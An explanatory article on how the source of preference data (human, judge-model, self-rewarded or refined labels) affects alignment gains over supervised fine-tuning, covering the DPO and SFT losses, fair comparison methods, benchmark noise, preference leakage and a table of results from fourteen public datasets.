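# How the source of preference data changes alignment gains over supervised fine-tuning

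## What preference data is and what it adds to supervised fine-tuning

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. Developers of language models use it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The labels can come from people, another language model, or the model being trained. Developers can also create the better response by rewriting the worse one, which removes the need for a judge. All of these methods produce data in the same format, so a developer can switch from one to another without changing the rest of the training procedure.

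### From base model to preference-tuned model

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. It mostly just continues the text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later training stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

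SFT accounts for most of the change from continuing text to answering prompts. To produce an SFT model, developers collect prompts with good responses, put them in a fixed format that separates the user's words from the assistant's, and train the model to predict the responses. The literature uses terms loosely, and *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how preference datasets work, calls an SFT model its "base model". A clearer name for the exact model from which preference training begins is the "starting checkpoint". The gain over SFT is the score after preference training minus the score of the SFT model used as the starting checkpoint.

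Preference training needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert gives two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells the user to practise the slides a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests a single run-through, one or two points for the audience to remember, and rest. Lambert uses the replies to illustrate style and does not rank them. If a labeller preferred the warmer reply, it would become the chosen response and the blunt one the rejected response. A labeller who valued brevity might choose the blunt reply instead, and training on the same text would then push a model in the opposite direction.

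Preference training is now one of several stages. Lambert says the Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Newer recipes use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, and some end by merging several specialist models into one. A finished model's score is therefore weak evidence about its preference data, and the comparison has to start from the checkpoint just before training on that data.

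### The SFT loss and the DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write the SFT loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response to it, and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the dataset of these examples. The model's adjustable weights are $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ as a reply to $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Because a model writes one token at a time, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer users rather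 than imitate them.

This formula has no term for a bad response. Training on an SFT dataset that includes the warm reply makes that reply more likely, but the dataset contains no information about what was wrong with the blunt one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses both responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

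The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now consists of preference pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"). The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the starting checkpoint. The subscript $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$. Each $\Delta_i$ is the response's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model, so it measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets in advance; *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sets it to 0.1.

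Before the first update, the model and its frozen copy agree, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both zero and the loss on any pair is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3. The gap $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ is then 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap, it would be the same if the log-probability of the chosen response had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected response by 6. A lower loss therefore does not guarantee that the chosen response has become more likely.

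The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, shows what one update does. Rafailov and colleagues derive it as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which they call the implicit reward. In words, an update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The factor in front of the two pushes is 0.5 at the start of training. In the example above it has dropped to about 0.38, and had the gap of 5 opened in the wrong direction it would be about 0.62.

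DPO raises the probability of the chosen response by taking the same step that SFT would take on it. A preference pair adds a step that lowers the probability of the rejected response, and a varying weight that scales both steps. A gain from DPO can therefore come partly from training on more good responses, which plain SFT could also have done.

The reason for $\beta$ and the reference model lies in the problem that DPO solves. Developers want a model whose responses earn a high reward $r(x,y)$, a numerical score for quality, without letting it drift far from where it started. The objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem,

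$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. The penalty on drift has not gone away. It enters implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

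A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point. With $\beta = 1$, the gap of 5 from the example would already give $\sigma(5)$, above 0.99, and the pair would have almost no further effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap would give $\sigma(0.5)$, about 0.62, and the pair would continue to change the model. Two experiments with different values of $\beta$ can therefore produce different results from the same data.

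The choice of reference model also depends on the data. The standard procedure in Rafailov and colleagues assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, and the model that wrote its responses may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between it and the model that wrote them.

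### Reward models and reinforcement learning

The older method uses the same pairs in two steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. They then trained a reward model, a language model whose output layer they replaced with one that gives a single number. Its loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, which is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. In the reinforcement-learning step, the SFT model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for departing from the original SFT model discourages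 text that exploits errors in the reward model. This step needs prompts but no further human labels. The model keeps learning from responses it has just written, whereas DPO in its basic form learns only from the responses already in the dataset.

### Prompts, responses and labels

The developer of a preference dataset chooses which prompts to use, who or what writes the responses, and who or what labels them. These choices produce what He and colleagues call the instructions, response pairs and annotations. Song (2026) uses the same division in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers construct such data, and writes each record as a triple $(x, \mathbf{y}, s)$. The prompt $x$ is drawn from a distribution of tasks, a procedure generates the candidate responses $\mathbf{y}$ from the prompt, and an evaluator produces the preference signal $s$ from the prompt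 and the responses. A developer can change any one of these three procedures without changing the other two.

*Investigating Public Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Ma, Li and Shang, 2024) sorts public SFT datasets by who prepared the instructions and who produced the responses. In Databricks' Dolly collection, people did both. In ShareGPT90K, users wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the responses. In Self-Instruct, a model produced both. Preference data also has these two sources and adds a third, the labeller.

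A phrase like "human preference data" specifies little about where the data came from. In the InstructGPT dataset, people ranked the responses. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the labellers, and OpenAI's own models wrote the responses. Most of those models were the SFT models that the company was about to train further.

On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy responses come from any other source, such as another model or a person ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts). Whether a dataset is on-policy therefore depends on which model is trained on it. Responses that were on-policy for OpenAI in 2022 are off-policy for anyone who trains a different model on them today. Even for the original model, the responses become less on-policy as it trains, because each update changes the model. Iterative DPO addresses this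 by repeatedly sampling new responses from the updated model, labeling them, and training on them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, classes it as an on-policy method for this reason. In a single round of DPO, researchers such as He and colleagues count samples from the starting checkpoint as on-policy.

### Four sources of preference data

The usual names for sources of preference data mostly refer to the labeller, but two of them also restrict who writes the responses.

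| Source | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual preferences | Any | Any | People | Ouyang and colleagues: contractors rank responses from OpenAI's models |
| Judge-labelled preferences | Any | Any | A model other than the one being trained | He and colleagues: a large open model scores responses from a pool of 17 models |
| Self-rewarded preferences | Any | The model being trained | The same model | Yuan and colleagues: the model writes four responses per prompt and scores each out of 5 |
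| Refined preferences | Any | Any for the rejected response; the chosen response is a rewritten version of it | The rewriting fixes the label, since the new version counts as better | Pan and colleagues cite work in which a "response improver" polishes the current model's output |

Some cases are hard to classify. A reward model that learned from human rankings and then labels new pairs counts as a judge under these definitions, even though its scores derive from human opinion. In self-rewarded data, the model being trained produces the responses and labels, but not necessarily the prompts. Yuan and colleagues had a separate, fixed model write the new prompts in their main experiments. For refined pairs, the rewriter may be a person, a stronger model or the model being trained, and a judge may also be involved. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model rewrites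 its first output using written feedback, a scoring function picks the best of several rewrites, and developers fine-tune on that rewrite. This is supervised training without pairs, but the same procedure would yield refined preferences if developers kept the first output as the rejected response.

The table also shows why the sources are hard to compare. Suppose a team has been training on a public dataset of manual preferences, with responses from older models, and switches to self-rewarding. The labels now come from a model instead of people, and the responses are on-policy instead of off-policy. If the new model scores higher, either change could be the cause, and so could the prompts if the team also wrote new ones. Moving from judge-labelled to refined pairs has a similar problem. It removes the judge's comparison, but it also replaces two separately written responses with an original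 and its revision, which may share most of their wording. He et al. complain that earlier work often credits "better annotations" with improvements that may come from unmeasured differences in the prompts or responses.

Researchers can separate some of these changes. People and a judge model can label the same responses to the same prompts, and an external judge can relabel responses that a self-rewarding model wrote and scored. Rewriting is harder to isolate because it produces a new response instead of labeling two existing ones, so any test of refined preferences against another source changes the text of the pairs along with the labels.

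## How to compare two sources fairly

Sources of preference data usually differ in several ways at once, so a fair comparison changes only one part of the data and checks whether the resulting difference is larger than chance would produce.

### The procedure in order

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint and report that checkpoint's own scores. Pan and colleagues used the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its SFT data is public, so they could leave out any prompt that the model had already seen.

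2. Use the same prompts for both sources. If one dataset has more maths prompts, the model may improve at maths regardless of who labelled the pairs.

3. Use the same number of pairs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained one model on 14 public datasets, which ranged from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs. With all 500,000 pairs from StackExchange, where users' votes supply the labels, the model's average score was 1.0 point above the SFT model's. With 60,908 of those pairs, it was 0.1 points below. The source had not changed, but the gain had disappeared.

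4. Use the same training loss, and spend the same effort on tuning it. A team that tries ten learning rates for its own data and one for the rival's is partly measuring its own effort. The loss can even decide the winner. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared refined pairs with pairs in which a judge chose between two of the model's own responses. With DPO, the refined pairs gained at most 0.55 points on their main benchmark and the judge-labelled pairs 4.00. They then tried APO-zero, a loss of their own that explicitly pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The refined pairs now gained 7.65 points and the judge-labelled pairs 4.65. A test with a single loss ranks the sources for that loss only.

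5. Change one part of the data, such as the labeller, and keep the rest.

6. Repeat each run with several random seeds. The seed fixes chance events such as the order of the training examples. Pan and colleagues report averages over three.

7. Add an SFT-on-chosen control, which trains the same checkpoint on the chosen responses alone. When Pan and colleagues did this, the control reproduced nearly all of the gain from one form of DPO. They gave it a learning rate of its own, twice the one they used for DPO, which is sensible because the two losses produce updates of different sizes.

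8. Report the gain over SFT for each skill as well as the average. One of the datasets that Ivison and colleagues tested came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' replies. Training on its 2023 votes raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.8 and cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. The average fell by only 2.1 points, which gives little hint of either change.

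### Why published gains do not line up

The main studies of preference data fail the first step when a reader sets them side by side, because they start from different models.

| Study | What it tests | Starting checkpoint | Main benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Self-rewarded preferences | Llama 2 70B base, after SFT by the same team | AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench |
| Ivison and colleagues | 14 public datasets | Tülu 2 13B SFT | 11 benchmarks in six skill groups |
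| He and colleagues | Labels, prompts and responses, each varied separately | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Six, including AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench |
| Pan and colleagues | Quality of the chosen and rejected responses | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2, IFEval, GSM8K and two others |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Refined against judge-labelled preferences | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after Meta's own SFT and preference training | MixEval-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 |

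Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences, so the last row measures what a further round of preference training adds, not the gain over SFT.

How much a dataset helps also depends on how strong the starting checkpoint is. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of pairs whose chosen responses would score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones would score 6. A model that already writes at level 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen responses more likely. They see this risk in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of its chosen responses. DPO on UltraFeedback pairs raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 points. Pan and colleagues also used UltraFeedback prompts, but they added responses from other models and rescored everything. One of their datasets raised the Tülu 3 SFT model's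 score on the same benchmark by 23.8 points. The starting checkpoint explains only part of the difference between these gains, but the gains alone still don't show which dataset was better.

A shared checkpoint is also not enough for a fair comparison, because the training and benchmarks can still differ. He et al. trained for one pass on 30,000 pairs, while Pan et al. trained for two passes on up to 41,633. AlpacaEval 2 is the only benchmark that both teams used.

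### What the usual benchmarks measure

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each reply from the model being tested with one from a fixed baseline, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. GPT-4 judges favour long replies, so most studies report a length-controlled win rate. This is calculated with a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difficulty of the question and the difference in length between the two replies. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction when the length difference is set to zero.

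This correction needs some replies about as long as the baseline's. If a model always writes more, the regression has to extrapolate to lengths outside its data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their runs. Further SFT on a stronger model's responses made the replies 1,883 characters longer on average and raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points, a gain they consider out of proportion to the model's results elsewhere. AlpacaEval 2 also has no reference answers, so a fluent reply with a factual error can win.

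MT-Bench is smaller. Its 80 two-turn conversations, which a GPT-4 judge scores from 1 to 10, are too few to separate models of similar quality. But it covers follow-up questions, which the other benchmarks here leave out. When He and colleagues trained on multi-turn prompts, the second-turn score rose by 0.7, and no single-turn benchmark improved.

IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether replies meet the requirements in its 541 prompts, such as a minimum number of words. A useless reply that meets them still passes. IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 scores can move in opposite directions. When Pan and colleagues trained one model on pairs with weak chosen responses from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of volunteers' conversations, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 2.5 points while its IFEval score fell by 7.8.

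GSM8K consists of school maths problems, with 1,319 in the test set, and a reply counts as correct if its final number matches the known answer. Many changes in preference data barely affect GSM8K scores. Across the main datasets that Pan and colleagues built, these scores ranged from 77.5 to 80.8, while AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 15.2 to 36.5.

MixEval-Hard draws 988 questions from 16 older benchmarks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether each reply agrees with the known answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues preferred it to AlpacaEval 2 because it is cheaper, has known answers, and ranks models almost as Chatbot Arena's voters do (a rank correlation of 0.96). That correlation covers models of very different quality, so it is weaker evidence that the benchmark can separate two versions of one model. Two-thirds of the questions test trivia, exam knowledge or reading comprehension, and only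 two questions test programming. More than half of the best model's 7.65-point gain came from the trivia questions, while its score on the exam questions fell from 43.7 to 39.0.

An average depends on which of these benchmarks it includes. He et al.'s best method of prompting a judge for labels raised the average over five benchmarks by 9.4 points. About 90% of that gain came from the three benchmarks on which a language model grades the replies. The gain was 20.0 points on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and 2.5 points on a suite that includes maths, coding and reasoning.

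### How large a gap has to be

The questions in a benchmark are a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. For a model with win rate $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this fluctuation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 35% win rate on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions is $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65 / 805}$, or about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 31.7% to 38.3%. AlpacaEval 2's judge gives degrees of preference instead of plain wins and losses, so the true standard error is slightly smaller. The same formula gives standard errors of about 1.2 points for a GSM8K score of 77%, 1.6 for a MixEval-Hard score of 41% and 1.9 for an IFEval score of 74%.

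The difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score alone, because both fluctuate. For two independent win rates near 35%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \times 1.7$, or about 2.4 points. The gap would have to reach 4.7 points to pass the usual 95% test.

A paired comparison does better by using the fact that both models answered the same questions. Some questions are easy to win and others are nearly impossible, and this affects both models alike. Subtracting one model's result from the other's, question by question, removes that shared part. Only the questions on which the models differ still count. If model A alone wins $n_A$ questions and model B alone wins $n_B$, the standard error of the difference in win rates is

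$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,n_A + n_B - \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose A wins 282 of the 805 questions (35%) and B wins 306 (38%). They both win on 234 of the same questions, so A alone wins 48 and B alone wins 72. The gap is 3.0 percentage points. The unpaired standard error is 2.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The paired standard error is about 1.4 points, which makes the gap 2.2 standard errors, past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Calculating the paired error requires the result for every question, so anyone who publishes a comparison should release those results. A reader who has only the two averages has to use the larger, unpaired error.

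Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise from training and from sampling the replies, but not the noise from the choice of questions, because every run answers the same ones. Pan and colleagues, for example, report a difference of 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 between two datasets with identical chosen responses and different rejected ones. Even as an average over three seeds, a gap that small needs a paired test before anyone relies on it.

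### Choosing the checkpoint on the test benchmark

Developers often save several checkpoints during training and keep the best one. If they choose it by its score on the test benchmark, the reported score is too high, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If 18 checkpoints were equally good and had independent errors of 1.6 points each, the best score would be about 2.9 points too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice because checkpoints from one run resemble each other and answer the same questions. It also differs between sources, because a source whose scores vary more between checkpoints is more likely to produce a lucky high score.

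D'Oosterlinck and colleagues provide unusually good evidence on this, because they saved a checkpoint after each of 18 passes through the data and published both the best score and the mean. They also tested on two versions of MixEval-Hard with different questions. With APO-zero, the best checkpoint from refined pairs beat the best one from judge-labelled pairs by 3.0 points on the June 2024 version and 0.6 on the August version. The lead in the mean score was steadier, at 2.9 points on the June version and 2.2 on the August version. With DPO, judge-labelled pairs led refined pairs by 2.2 points in mean score on the June version, and the two were level on the August version.

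The simplest remedy is to fix the length of training in advance. Another is to choose the checkpoint using separate prompts, then run the test benchmark once. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came close to this with AlpacaEval 2, which they ran only on the two checkpoints that had done best on MixEval-Hard. The judge-labelled pairs, under their best loss, produced a larger gain on AlpacaEval 2 than the refined pairs did (7.6 points against 5.1). The same bias affects the learning rate, $\beta$ and anything else a developer tunes on test scores.

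### When the labeller is related to the grader

Many studies use one of OpenAI's models to produce or label the training data, then use another, or the same one, to grade the result. The trained model may learn patterns that the grader rates highly, and its score will then rise more than its quality. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model on each set of answers, so that each large model had one "student". Finally, they compared the students in pairs on ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2, with the large models as judges. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, their leakage score simplifies to

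$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - W_{ij}}{W_{ii} + W_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - W_{ji}}{W_{jj} + W_{ji}}\right)$$

The score is zero if both judges agree. If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with Qwen 2.5 14B.

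Those students had learned to imitate text that the judge had written, whereas labels carry less of the judge's style. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on human-written data, had GPT-4o and Gemini each label pairs of responses, and trained on the labels with DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2% on average, with 7.7% on ArenaHard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The AlpacaEval 2 score means the judges disagreed by roughly 3 points, which is not clearly distinguishable from chance on 805 questions. The experiment covered only one student and one pair of judges, so leakage from labels may be higher in other settings.

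Using a different judge from the same company as the model that wrote the training text helps, but less when the two models are closely related. When Li and colleagues kept the training text from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash but switched the judges to GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. Training text from a model that had itself learned from the judge's outputs was almost as bad as text from the judge, with scores of 19% to 22%.

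Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini judges dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on subjective tasks such as writing. A comparison is therefore safer with a grader from an unrelated model family and at least one benchmark that has known answers.

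These results suggest that refined preferences are more exposed to leakage than judge-labelled ones, because the model trains on the rewriter's text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo both to rewrite responses and to label pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo also grades AlpacaEval 2. Any leakage should have favoured their refined pairs on that benchmark, yet the judge-labelled pairs scored higher.

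## Labels from people, and how they compare with model labels

Public datasets with model labels have often produced larger gains than those with human labels, but the datasets also differ in prompts, responses and size. When researchers at Google had a model relabel pairs that people had already labelled, the two sets of labels gave about equal results on two tasks, and the model's labels gave better results on a third.

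### How people label pairs

Most projects ask annotators to choose between two responses. *DxHF* (2025), which proposes a new interface for this work, describes the usual routine. The annotator reads the conversation and both responses, compares the responses and submits a preference. Other projects ask annotators to rate each response separately on several qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The developer then has to combine the ratings to decide which response is better.

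Three well-known datasets show how much the procedure varies. For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers talked to language models and picked one of two replies at each turn. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the workers looked for the more helpful and less harmful reply, and produced about 169,000 pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as low in quality by current standards, because the prompts were simple, the models were weak, and checks on the annotators were limited.

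NVIDIA's HelpSteer (2023) is smaller and more tightly controlled. Annotators took a training course and had to pass preliminary assignments, and staff reviewed their work by hand. The annotators rated each response on several qualities. To turn the ratings into preference pairs, Ivison and colleagues averaged each response's ratings, leaving out verbosity.

Chatbot Arena's votes come from visitors, who ask whatever they like, rather than from hired annotators. Ivison and colleagues removed ties from this data. They also removed longer conversations, because each vote covers the whole exchange and the two models' conversations diverge after the first turn.

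HelpSteer3-Preference, a more recent dataset from NVIDIA (2025), has 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models, labeled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to label science questions, experience as a software engineer to label code, and fluency to label text in other languages. They could search the web but not use a language model.

Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They justified their choice in a sentence or two. If anyone marked both responses as invalid, Wang and colleagues dropped the pair. Otherwise they kept the three ratings that agreed best, dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2, and rounded their average. For example, if the ratings were −2, 1, 2 and 2, they would keep 1, 2 and 2, which average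 1.67 and round to 2. Ratings of −1, 1 and 1 would round to zero. The released dataset includes these ties, but the team did not train reward models on them.

### Agreement and cost

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator answered $i$ and another answered $j$ on the same pair, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if their answers were unrelated. The weights $w_{ij}$ make large disagreements count more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The dataset scores 0.89, but the team calculated this after removing outlying ratings and disputed pairs. The figure therefore describes the cleaned labels and overstates how often annotators agreed in the first place.

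The MultiPref dataset keeps more of the disagreement. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two crowdworkers judged each of its 10,461 pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the dataset, reports that 26% of the individual judgements were ties after very long texts were filtered out. Forcing annotators to choose would turn many of these ties into nearly random labels.

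The Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that people who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 73–77% of the time. This limits how well any judge can match human labels. Suppose every pair of summaries has a right answer and each person finds it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If they agree 75% of the time, $q$ is about 0.85, and even a perfect judge would match one person's labels only about 85% of the time.

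Human labels also reflect surface features such as length, to a degree that varies between datasets, so using them does not in itself remove the preference for longer responses. Hauptvogel and colleagues tested a rule that picks the longer response. On HH-RLHF, it matched the human label 52% of the time when it applied, barely better than chance. On a smaller set of pairs from MT-Bench, labelled mostly by graduate students, it matched 70% of the time.

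Labels from people cost much more than labels from models. Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.67 with a person and $0.06 with GPT-4, at 2023 prices. The human figure assumes about $0.11 per 50 words for 304 words of text. The model figure covers two passes, with the order of the summaries swapped to offset any preference for the first or second position. At those rates, labeling 40,000 pairs would cost about $27,000 with one person per pair and $2,400 with the model. Using three to five annotators per pair would multiply the human cost, and the estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of specialists.

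### Fourteen datasets on one starting checkpoint

In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared the 14 public datasets by using DPO to train Tülu 2 13B SFT on each one separately. Two of the datasets are versions of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. One uses GPT-4's overall score for each response, and the other averages its scores for separate aspects. The first row below gives the SFT model's scores. In the other rows, the average column gives the score after DPO training, and the six skill columns give the change from the SFT model.

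| Group | Dataset | Pairs | Average | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | SFT model | – | 56.8 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| Web | SHP-2 | 500,000 | 56.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −4.8 | +5.6 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Web | StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −5.5 | +10.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Human | PRM800k | 6,949 | 56.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 | +1.5 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |
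| Human | Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +1.9 | −24.5 | +6.6 |
| Human | Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 51.5 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −7.4 | +0.1 | −33.7 | +6.5 |
| Human | AlpacaFarm, human labels | 9,686 | 56.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Human | HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −1.5 | +9.0 | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Human | HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +3.7 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
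| Synthetic | AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | 19,465 | 56.9 | −0.1 | +1.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 | −2.3 | +2.1 |
| Synthetic | Capybara | 7,563 | 57.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Synthetic | Orca Pairs | 12,859 | 57.2 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.9 | +1.3 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| Synthetic | Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −1.9 | +11.6 | +1.3 | +3.6 |
| Synthetic | UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 60.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +11.0 | +0.3 | +6.9 |
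| Synthetic | UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | 60,908 | 61.0 | −0.1 | +3.1 | +0.8 | +12.7 | +0.1 | +8.6 |

The best dataset raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, the only large gains. Reasoning rose by at most 3.1 points and coding by at most 1.5, and several datasets lowered both. Factuality stayed within 0.7 points of the SFT score, which suggests that preference training of this kind adds little knowledge. Safety had little room to improve because the SFT model already scored 91.8.

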